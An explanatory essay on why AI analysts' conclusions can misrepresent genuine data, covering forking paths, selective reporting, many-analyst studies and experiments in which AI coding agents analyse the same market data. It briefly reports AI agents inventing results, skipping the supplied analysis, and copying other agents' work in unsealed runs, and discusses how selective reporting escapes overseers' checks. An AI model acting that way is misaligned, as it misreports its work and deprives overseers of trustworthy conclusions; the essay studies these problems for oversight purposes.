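# Why grounding in primary data does not fix unfaithful AI conclusions

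## How a conclusion can misrepresent genuine data

An AI analyst is an AI agent that carries out a whole data analysis. It cleans the data, picks and runs the statistical models, and writes the conclusion. The overseer is the person or body that decides whether to rely on that conclusion, such as a journal editor, a regulator or a manager with a budget to approve. A natural first requirement is grounding, which means that every claim traces back to real primary data and to computations the agent actually ran on them. A fully grounded conclusion can still be unfaithful, meaning that it misstates what the analysis as a whole found or hides the choices on which it depended. Statisticians worked out most of the reasons for this while studying human researchers, well before AI agents could analyse a dataset on their own.

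*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that in pilot runs, some agents confidently reported invented results, and others recalled published findings from their training data without analysing the file provided. Grounding catches both failures by matching each reported number to the output of a real computation, but it does not establish which computation the agent should have run.

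### A toy example

Suppose a company hires 200 people and randomly assigns 100 of them to a training course. Some weeks later, everyone still on the payroll takes a test.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Left before the test | 20 | 5 |
| Passed the test | 48 | 52 |
| Pass rate, counting everyone | 48% | 52% |
| Pass rate, counting only those who stayed | 60% (48 of 80) | 54.7% (52 of 95) |

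An agent asked whether training raises the pass rate has two obvious ways to answer. If it counts everyone, training lowers the rate (48% with training, 52% without). If it counts only the people who stayed, training raises it (60% with training, 54.7% without). All four figures are correct and reproducible. A fork is a point in an analysis with two or more defensible options, such as the choice here of whom to count. A specification is one complete path through all the forks, and it yields one estimate.

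The question "does training raise the pass rate?" is too loose to determine which answer is right. The analyst needs to define an estimand, which is the exact quantity to be estimated, stated independently of the method. Drug regulators have had to address this because patients often drop out of trials. In *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US drug regulator, the FDA, asks trial planners to define the estimand in advance and to say how it treats events such as a patient stopping treatment. One option is to count stopping as a treatment failure, for example when a patient quits because of toxicity. Applied to the company, that option gives the comparison of 48% with 52%, which suits an employer who wants to know how many qualified staff a course will produce.

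The comparison among stayers doesn't quite show whether training helps the people who stay, because leaving happens after the training and may have been caused by it. If the course drives out weak workers, the pass rate among the remaining trained workers goes up even if nobody learned anything. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, faced the same problem in a randomised study of the Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and the programme changed who had a job. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but it could not guarantee that their employed members would be comparable later.

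Lee's remedy was to compute a range, which we can also do with the toy numbers. If training never persuades anyone to stay who would otherwise have left, then about 15 of the 95 untrained stayers would have quit had they taken the course, but nobody knows which 15. If all of them passed the test, the other 80 have a pass rate of 46.3% (37 of 80). If all of them failed, the other 80 have a pass rate of 65% (52 of 80). The pass rate among trained stayers is 60%, so the effect of training on people who would stay either way is between a loss of 5 points and a gain of nearly 14, before allowing for chance. These data show that trained stayers passed more often, but they cannot support the causal claim that training helps those who stay.

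Trained researchers often do this. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers had dropped cases or adjusted their estimates using a variable that the treatment could plausibly have affected. The resulting bias can be in either direction and of any size. An AI agent that drops the leavers is therefore doing something common in published research, and a reviewer could easily accept it.

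### From an estimate to a verdict

With only 100 people in each group of the toy example, chance would produce some difference in pass rates even if the course did nothing. Researchers usually judge this with the p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's informal definition of a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. The model usually includes a null hypothesis, most often that there is no effect. For the company's data, the p-value is about 0.57 when everyone is counted and about 0.48 when only stayers are, so if training made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear around half the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

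A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. If we count everyone, the interval for the effect of training runs from a fall of about 18 points to a rise of about 10. If we count only stayers, it runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 20. Both intervals include zero, and each includes the estimate from the other count. A careful analyst would say that 200 workers are too few to show whether training causes a rise or a fall.

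Whether a conclusion calls a claim supported depends on the verdict rule chosen to turn estimates into "supported" or "not supported". If one estimate is negative and one is positive, the claim that training helps is supported under a rule that requires only one favourable estimate, but not under a rule that requires all of them to be favourable. A rule based on p < 0.05 would reject the claim for both estimates, and a careless writer might then report that training has no effect. That would be a mistake, because a large p-value is compatible with many effects besides zero. The ASA statement advises against basing a scientific conclusion or policy decision solely on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Confidence intervals help somewhat. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people who see them make fewer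 definitive claims that an effect is present or absent, though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

### Where unfaithfulness gets in

A grounded analysis can go wrong when choosing which specifications to run, when choosing which of them to report, and finally when drawing a conclusion.

The choice of which models to run is the hardest to see from outside, because there is no record of a model that nobody ran. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, could observe this choice because their agents logged every model they tried separately from the one they reported. The researchers gave the agents opposing beliefs about immigration and asked whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Two agents with opposite beliefs fitted nearly the same simple model and got nearly the same negative estimate.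 One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and tried models that adjust for them. Either response could appear in a respectable paper, but they leave the agents with different sets of results to choose from.

Analysts can disagree without any of them being unfaithful. Suppose four analysts work on the company's data. The first counts everyone and the second counts only stayers, each for a reason settled beforehand, and both state their choice plainly. Their results conflict, but neither has hidden anything. The second may be making the methodological mistake described above, but a reader who knows about the choice can argue with it. This kind of honest divergence is common. Human teams testing one hypothesis on one dataset regularly reach conflicting conclusions, and AI agents do so even after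 the experimenters fix the estimand. The third analyst computes both comparisons, likes the second better and reports only that one. This is selective reporting, which means choosing which analyses to present based on their results. It is called p-hacking when the aim is statistical significance. The fourth computes 48% against 52% and writes that the course raised the pass rate. This is misstatement, the easiest of these failures to catch because the number contradicts the sentence next to it.

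An analyst can easily make a conclusion unfaithful by accident. If the analyst who counted only those who stayed leaves the words "among those who stayed" out of the summary, readers can no longer see that choice, and the conclusion misrepresents the data even though every number is correct.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make, while collecting and analysing data, about when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Few of these decisions have one correct answer. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that the cut-off for discarding a reaction time as too slow ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of the cut-offs was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could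 justify any of them.

To show how far this freedom extends, Simmons and his co-authors ran a real experiment and drew an impossible conclusion from it. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. The participants were real, the statistical method was legitimate and the reported figures were true. Later in the paper, they disclosed that there had been 34 students and a third song. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, without deciding in advance when to stop. They had also collected many other measures, including political orientation and opinions about Canadian quarterbacks. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value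 was 0.33.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Take 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist. Each has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one significant result is the remainder:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An analyst who runs all 20 and shows only the best one will have a false finding to show about 64% of the time.

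Twenty specifications on a single dataset will usually produce at least one false alarm less often than twenty independent tests would. The specifications share the same people and most of the same measurements, so a fluke that pushes one p-value below 0.05 tends to lower others too. The average false alarm rate is still one in twenty, but the false alarms cluster in fewer datasets. If the 20 specifications were identical, the chance of at least one false alarm would be just 5%. Simmons and colleagues simulated tests of two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and of their average. At least one of the three tests was significant in 9.5% of samples of pure noise, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. Because of this clustering, ten significant specifications from one dataset are also much weaker support than significant results from ten separate studies.

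Correlation between outcome measures does not keep false positives rare when an analyst has several choices to make. When a simulated researcher could also add participants after a disappointing result, choose whether to control for gender, and drop one of three conditions, the false-positive rate reached 61%.

### The garden of forking paths

Researchers can misrepresent genuine data by trying different analyses until one works. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that the same problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test and has no wish to cheat.

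Gelman and Loken write the result of a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analytic choices, such as exclusions, coding, control variables and which comparison to focus on. With preregistration, which means fixing the analysis plan in a dated record before seeing the results, φ stays the same whatever the data look like. With fishing, the researcher computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think an intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), is common. The researcher computes only one test, but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. A p-value measures how often a result so extreme would turn up across datasets that might have occurred, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with datasets they never saw.

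The company's analyst could do this without noticing. Suppose the analyst plans to count everyone, then opens the file, sees that 20 trained workers have left, and sincerely reasons that people who never took the test can hardly count as having failed it. If only 5 had left from each group, the analyst might never have thought of this. The analyst runs only one analysis, so there is no discarded result to disclose.

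Gelman and Loken take examples from published psychology. Two teams, writing in the same journal in the same year, linked women's menstrual cycles to their behaviour, one to wearing red or pink and the other to voting. The first team compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. The second compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the rest. Each team found significance with its own comparison, and either comparison could have passed for standard practice. Gelman and Loken did not accuse anyone of "fishing", and they regretted having used the word earlier, because researchers who know they ran only one test take it as an accusation and can truthfully deny it. They also acknowledged that having many possible comparisons would do little harm where true effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

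Telling an AI analyst not to p-hack therefore does not solve the problem, even if it obeys perfectly. It can follow that instruction by looking at the data, making a sensible choice and running a single model.

### What rerunning the code can confirm

An overseer can rerun the agent's code on its data to confirm that the reported number is real, but the rerun won't show how the agent chose the analysis. Suppose two agents submit the same script, the one that counts only stayers. The first agent chose that comparison before seeing any results. The second computed both comparisons and kept the flattering one. The scripts return identical estimates and p-values, but only the first agent's p-value has its textbook meaning. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation depends on assumptions about how the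 analysis was conducted, including that intermediate results did not determine which analyses to present.

Methodological review can miss this problem too. Miao and colleagues note that a selected analysis may combine standard methods, reasonable controls and reproducible code, yet be unusual among the analyses the agent could have reported. Access to the data does not solve the problem either. Simmons and colleagues favoured posting data but doubted that it would be enough, partly because readers would have to redo the analysis to learn how much the result depended on father's age, and partly because a researcher who is allowed to omit a condition from the report can presumably omit it from the posted data.

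According to Wasserstein and Lazar, the overseer needs to know at least how many analyses the researcher ran, which ones, and how the researcher chose which to report. A script that contains only the final model does not include any of this information.

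## What happened when many human teams analysed the same data

In a many-analysts experiment, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset, so differences between their answers must come from how they analysed the data. The spread of their estimates or conclusions is called the dispersion. Organisers often remove the usual incentives to distort a result, for example by promising co-authorship whatever a team finds, but the dispersion has remained large.

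### Red cards in soccer

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. It included the number of matches and cards for each of 146,028 player-referee pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question judged skin tone from photographs on a five-point scale.

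The organisers compared the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean that skin tone made no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, so the odds of a red card were 31% higher at the dark end of the scale than at the light end. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, and the other nine found no significant relationship.

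That range makes the typical disagreement look bigger than it was, because 24 of the 29 estimates fell between 1.02 and 1.48. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which rules out almost nothing. The verdicts on significance are more troubling. One team found almost no effect, but its estimate of 1.03 was significant because the interval was very narrow (1.01 to 1.05). Another team's estimate of 1.28 was not significant because its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13. An overseer who saw only the verdicts would not have known that the significant effect was the smaller of the two.

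The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the variables an analyst adjusts for. Every team accounted for the number of matches, but the player's position was the only other covariate used in more than half of the analyses. The teams also used different statistical models. Both the lowest and the highest estimates came from versions of Poisson regression, a standard method for counts.

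The teams argued about whether to adjust for a player's league and club. A team leader had noticed that this adjustment might explain some of the non-significant results. But the data recorded only the player's league and club at the time of collection, and a player could have received a red card years earlier at another club. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their models without it, then let each team decide which version to submit.

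Differences in skill explained little of the spread in results. Among the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and the estimates were about equally spread out in both groups. Peer review didn't resolve the differences either. After the first round, each team received comments from about five others who had seen its methods but not its results, and could then revise its analysis. The final estimates of highly rated teams had a median of 1.31, against 1.28 for the rest. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), a many-analysts study in epidemiology, cites a later reanalysis in which teams that their peers had more confidence in got more similar results.

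Even if every team had reached the same estimate, that would not have shown that referees discriminate, because the data could not separate referees' decisions from differences in how players behaved. At the end of the project, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. Their agreement with the claim that referee bias was the likely cause averaged only 3.37 on a seven-point scale. A summary reading "analysts confirm referee bias" would have misrepresented the work of nearly everyone involved.

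### Similar numbers, different verdicts

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses. The teams' main task was to answer yes or no to each hypothesis. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes the data as scans of 108 people making decisions under risk, and explains that each hypothesis concerned whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to some feature of the task. Raw scans need a lot of cleaning before analysts can test hypotheses, and *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that no two teams cleaned them in the same way.

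On five of the nine hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of the teams answered yes, so a reader who saw only one team's answer could easily have seen the minority answer. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* lists the choice of software and the correction for multiple testing among the reasons teams disagreed. A scan contains many thousands of points, so analysts need a much stricter threshold than 0.05, and they have several accepted ways to set one. Some teams reported different answers even though their statistical maps were highly correlated at earlier stages of the analysis.

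A large experiment on attitudes to the welfare state had the same difficulty. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They gave the teams surveys from 31 countries, with six questions on what governments should provide, such as health care and pensions. They also supplied two measures of immigration, the stock (the share of immigrants in the population) and the flow (the net change in that stock). Each team first reproduced part of a well-known study, then designed its own analysis and submitted a plan before running it.

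Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. Slightly more than half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which made 89 conclusions in total. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 concluded that the data could not be used to test it. The teams could revise their work after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

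Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, objected that Breznau and colleagues had judged the variation by statistical significance. On a standardised scale, 90% of the estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037. By that measure, a large change in immigration goes with a barely noticeable change in support for social policy, and the teams were almost unanimous.

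This objection is right about the sizes, and it matters to anyone who wants to know whether immigration transforms attitudes to the welfare state. It is less help to an overseer who receives a single report with a verdict, because that report could have said that the data supported the hypothesis or that they contradicted it, depending on which team wrote it. Teams also differed in how they drew a verdict from their results. Breznau and colleagues found that the share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so teams with similar results interpreted them differently.

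Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, added that the teams were really testing several hypotheses, because they could choose from many measures of immigration and policy support. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to copy a situation social scientists commonly face.

### Why coded choices explained so little

Breznau and colleagues expected that observing each team's work closely would explain far more of the variation in estimates than earlier experiments had. They went through every model and identified 166 decisions, counting team characteristics such as expertise and beliefs. They then used the 107 decisions that at least three teams shared to predict the estimates. Research design explained 2.6% of the variance and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. The analysis left 95.2% of the variance unexplained.

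It is tempting to read that figure as meaning that the results were random, but a given model run on a given file generally returns the same estimate every time. The figure means that the listed choices, mostly taken one at a time, did not predict where an estimate would land. Here is an invented example with two forks and four possible estimates:

| | Immigration as a stock | Immigration as a flow |
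|---|---|---|
| All countries | +1 | −1 |
| Some countries left out | −1 | +1 |

The average across the two rows is zero whether an analyst measures immigration as a stock or as a flow. The choice of countries also makes no difference on average. Each choice alone explains 0% of the variance, but the two together explain all of it. Breznau and colleagues looked for such combinations, but with only 87 cases at the team level, they could fit only a handful at once. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) cites a later simulation based on the same experiment, in which combinations of choices explained much of the meaningful variation but no single choice explained much.

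A reviewer who approves each choice separately therefore learns little about the result. Every entry in the toy table combines two acceptable choices, and the estimates still differ in sign.

### Nonstandard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary across different random samples. In *Nonstandard Errors*, a finance study, Menkveld and colleagues (2024) argue that estimates also vary when different researchers analyse the same sample, and they call this added uncertainty the nonstandard error. They measured it by having 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same trading data. An earlier version of the paper reported six hypotheses and described the nonstandard errors as "on par with standard errors".

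We can work out roughly what that would mean for a published interval. Suppose the two errors are equal in size and independent of each other. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if each is 1, the total is:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It would have to extend about 2.77 standard errors to allow for the choice of analyst as well. At its usual width, it would contain the value around which the analysts' estimates centre only about 83% of the time, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If all the analysts share a mistake, that value is wrong and the interval would contain the true value even less often.

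When asked, the teams underestimated how much results would vary between teams. An analyst who sincerely reports a confidence interval is therefore likely to make readers too confident, and asking that analyst how much other analysts' results would differ is a poor substitute for having others analyse the data.

Menkveld and colleagues also found that dispersion fell as they added stages of peer review, and the earlier version of the paper called the decline after feedback significant. That version found that the size of the nonstandard errors varied only weakly with reproducibility and peer ratings, whereas the published abstract reports smaller errors for more reproducible or more highly rated research. A fall in dispersion does not show that the estimates became more accurate. Teams may correct real errors after reading a criticism, but they may also drop a sound approach because reviewers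 found it unusual.

### From single datasets to a hundred studies

The experiments mostly don't allow us to rank fields by how much their analysts disagree. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024) looked for social-science experiments with comparable estimates and standard errors from every analyst, and found only three papers. The brain-imaging experiment was unsuitable because the teams' main answers were yes or no, and the immigration experiment was unsuitable because each team had submitted several estimates for the same hypothesis.

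Work in ecology suggests that how much results vary between teams depends heavily on the dataset, even within one field. In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould and colleagues (2025) had 174 teams analyse one or both of two datasets. The first was used to test whether blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings in the nest. On average the teams found that they do, but the estimates ranged almost continuously from a large reduction to none. The second was used to test whether grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were significant in one direction or the other, and a few were extreme outliers. An overseer who commissioned a single analysis would probably have got the direction right for the blue tits, but for the eucalyptus the direction would have depended much more on which team they chose.

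A project covering many datasets can show how common each situation is. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. At least five reanalysts independently tested each claim on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a small tolerance. But 74% reached the original conclusion, while 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

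The 74% is an average over studies that varied widely in robustness. If every reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five reanalysts of a study would agree about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The Max Planck Institute's summary, *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026), reports unanimous agreement in about a third of cases, so the disagreements were concentrated in some of the studies. It adds that observational studies were less robust than experiments, and that experienced researchers were as likely to diverge as anyone else. For an overseer, the type of study therefore seems to be a better warning sign than the analyst's experience.

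It is less clear why a quarter of the reanalyses failed to find the original effect. The original researchers may have picked their most favourable specification, in which case new analysts would tend to find weaker effects. But the final percentages are also compatible with small effects near the threshold for significance, which would produce many such failures even if every original researcher had run one honest analysis.

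### Do analysts find what they already believe?

Silberzahn and colleagues tested whether analysts' prior beliefs had influenced their results. Before team leaders received the data, the researchers asked them how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between these initial beliefs and the final estimates was 0.14 (95% interval −0.25 to 0.49), compared with 0.43 for beliefs at the time of the final report. Silberzahn and colleagues took this as a sign that the analysts had changed their minds in response to their results, which fits the pattern better than confirmation bias does. With 29 teams, though, the interval for initial beliefs is wide enough to include a fairly strong influence of prior belief.

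Breznau and colleagues also found no significant link with attitudes to immigration or belief in the hypothesis. Borjas and Breznau then reanalysed the same experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Before the analysis, the participants had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, 9 as anti-immigration and the rest as in between, based on these answers.

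| | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 31 | 9 |
| Average estimated effect on support for social programmes | +0.014 | −0.019 |
| Estimates significantly positive | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Estimates significantly negative | 2.8% | 11.9% |

The gap between the two averages was small but grew to 0.085 (p = 0.008) once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines.

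Borjas and Breznau attribute the difference between the two findings to the earlier statistical model, which included the teams' attitudes alongside their modelling choices. If anti-immigration teams tend to choose the flow measure, and that measure tends to give lower estimates, then a regression that compares only teams using the same measure would show no effect of attitudes. It would hold constant the choice through which attitudes affected the estimates. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warned of the same mistake in experiments, where researchers adjust for a variable that the treatment may have changed.

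Borjas and Breznau traced this route through five choices: whether to combine the survey questions into one outcome, whether to use stock or flow, whether to use a multilevel model, whether to include every country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. Differences in how teams combined these choices accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% when a team's attitudes were measured another way. These percentages are probably too high. Borjas and Breznau scored each combination by the average estimate of the models that used it, and only anti-immigration teams had used the combinations with the lowest scores. Those scores therefore came entirely from the estimates they were meant to explain, and would also reflect anything else unusual about those teams.

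The earlier model is only part of the answer, however. Breznau and colleagues had also computed simple correlations between attitudes and estimates, which require no modelling choices, and those were not significant either. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the gap becomes large only after adjusting for academic discipline. Such an adjustment can uncover a real effect. If sociologists were more favourable to immigration than political scientists but had been trained in methods that give lower estimates, the two tendencies would cancel out in the full sample, and a comparison within each discipline would be fairer. With only 71 teams, the adjustment can also produce an association by chance.

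Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, think it was an accident. They reproduced the published numbers, then argued that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines had effectively excluded four teams, whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis. If a model gives each category of discipline its own baseline, the baseline for a category with only one team absorbs that team completely, so the team doesn't contribute to the comparison of attitudes. When they changed the coding, the effect was not significant. It also disappeared when they built the outcome and weighted the estimates as the 2022 paper had.

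Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that the alleged coding error did not exist and that nothing in the comment required them to change their conclusions.

Both sides tested many specifications and got nearly opposite results. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect of ideology in 88.2% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84, and the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that 81 showed no significant effect. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. The tallies differ because each side decided which models were reasonable enough to include.

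The evidence that beliefs drove the estimates in this experiment is weak. The unadjusted gap is small, there were only nine anti-immigration teams, and the result depends on a control whose role Borjas and Breznau did not predict. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate influence of beliefs. Participants were also not randomly assigned their views, so even a solid correlation could have come from another difference between the teams.

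### What the organisers could not see

A link between teams' beliefs and their results would still not show how it arose. Borjas and Breznau suggest it could arise innocently, because research takes time and people tend to stop looking once they have a result that makes a good story. A researcher who expects immigration to erode support for welfare will be satisfied with a negative estimate and stop, while a colleague with other expectations keeps working. One would need to know what each team tried and when it stopped to distinguish this from deliberate selection or a plan settled in advance.

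The experiments recorded very little about the models that teams tried and discarded. Silberzahn and colleagues encouraged teams to present their results as they would in a journal article, and some teams built a series of models and reported the one they considered most appropriate. Breznau and colleagues collected plans in advance and an average of 17.5 models per team, but only the models that teams chose to submit. Borjas and Breznau note that the data don't show how far researchers experimented with other specifications, or why they discarded them.

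The spread of the teams' answers cannot show whether they reported selectively, because it measures only how far apart the submitted answers are. If all 29 soccer teams had privately tried ten models and submitted the one with the largest effect, their estimates might have been closer together, but they would all have been too high. The organisers had good reason to expect less selective reporting than in ordinary research, because the soccer teams knew that other analysts would examine their work and the immigration teams were sure of co-authorship whatever they found. Researchers who need a positive result to get published have neither safeguard, so the disagreement in these experiments is little evidence of how common selective reporting is elsewhere.

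## What happened when AI agents analysed the same data

Many researchers already hand part of their data analysis to AI. Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026 for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, are programs that write and run code on their own. Although 81% of respondents had used AI in their research, only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists and 6% in public health. The survey probably overstated use at the time, because the researchers recruited respondents for a study that offered access to Claude.

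Copies of the same AI model can produce different analyses from the same prompt, even though they share their training and don't have the different careers and disciplines that set human teams apart. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word from a range of likely ones, so two runs can diverge early.

### 150 agents and six questions about the stock market

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) reused the design of Menkveld's finance experiment with AI agents in place of human teams. They ran 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 on its more expensive Opus 4.6. Each agent received trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The files came to 66 GB and more than 7 billion rows.

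The agents had to say whether six features of the market had changed over the decade. For each, an agent proposed a measure, estimated its average change per year, tested whether that change differed from zero and explained the result in a report. Nobody pushed the agents towards a particular answer. They worked in sealed environments because some agents in unsealed trial runs had found and copied other agents' work. All three stages of the experiment cost $1,558, whereas Menkveld's human teams had put in roughly 27 years of work in total.

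The table shows the agents' results before any feedback. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The last column shows the choice that explained the most variance between agents.

| Feature of the market | Median change per year | Interquartile range | Most important choice (share of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Signed or absolute values (17%) |
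| Quoted spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values (88%) |
| Realised spread | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values (21%) |
| Price impact | −10.31% | 10.34 | Which measure to use (62%) |

The question about trading volume was only whether it had changed. An analyst can measure volume by counting the shares traded or by adding up the money paid for them. Suppose people trade 100 shares a day at $200 each, and some years later trade 70 a day at $400. Share volume has fallen by 30%, but dollar volume has risen by 40%, from $20,000 to $28,000. SPY's price rose a great deal over the decade, so the same thing happened in the real data. The 90 agents that chose dollar volume found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that chose share volume found a decline of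 about 4.6% a year.

Agents that made the same choice got nearly the same estimates, and all 150 were statistically significant. An overseer who read only one report would have seen strong evidence either that trading had grown or that it had shrunk. Both answers are correct, but an overseer cannot tell which choice produced the answer if the report contains only "trading volume rose".

The agents agreed most on the quoted spread, which is the gap between the lowest price at which someone is offering to sell and the highest price at which someone is offering to buy. The instructions defined it this way, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. Their estimates for the realised spread had an interquartile range of more than 5 points, even though the instructions described it too, as roughly the profit that a trader earns by standing ready to buy and sell. The instructions didn't specify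 whether a large trade should count for more than a small one.

Even a purely computational step could reverse the sign of an estimate. In an efficient market, past price changes should not help predict the next one, so the correlation between returns in one period and the next, called autocorrelation, should be zero. Many agents therefore used autocorrelation to measure efficiency. A move from −0.05 to −0.10 is a fall in the autocorrelation but a rise in its distance from zero. Agents that tracked the signed value found a median decline of 0.6% a year, while those that tracked the distance from zero found a median increase of 1.6%. The sign of such an estimate means little unless the reader knows which version the agent used.

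The differences were also large compared with the uncertainty the agents reported. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, calculate that the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was 0.6 to 15 times the median agent's standard error across the six questions, and more than 3 times on four of them.

### Each model has its own habits

Much of the disagreement followed the line between the two models.

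| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 agents | Opus 4.6 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measured efficiency by autocorrelation | 87% | 0% |
| Took logarithms of the quoted spread | 10% | 86% |
| Gave every trade equal weight in the realised spread | 79% | 18% |
| Measured volume in dollars | 50% | 80% |

All 50 Opus agents measured efficiency with the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions. So someone who picks a model to analyse data is also partly picking a method, probably without knowing it.

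These habits also mean that no single figure describes how much AI analysts disagree. Across all 150 agents, 58% measured efficiency by autocorrelation, but that share depends on Gao and Xiao's choice to run twice as many Sonnet agents as Opus agents. If they had run twice as many Opus agents as Sonnet agents, the same habits would have produced about 29%.

### Peer review and imitation

In the second stage, each agent received two written reviews of its report, one from Sonnet and one from Opus, and then revised its work. Gao and Xiao report that 42% of agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point per year. The spread between agents barely changed, because the reviewers raised different problems with different agents. On trading volume, 41% of agents moved towards the overall median and 40% moved away from it. Menkveld's human teams reduced their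 spread by 47% over four stages, but they studied another market and mostly different questions.

The reviews may still have corrected some mistakes, but Gao and Xiao had no true answers with which to check.

In the third stage, each agent read the five reports with the highest review scores and revised its work again. The effect depended on how far those reports agreed. Four of the five measured price impact (how far trading moves prices) trade by trade. The share of agents using that approach rose from 56% to 99%, and the interquartile range fell from 10.34 to 2.09.

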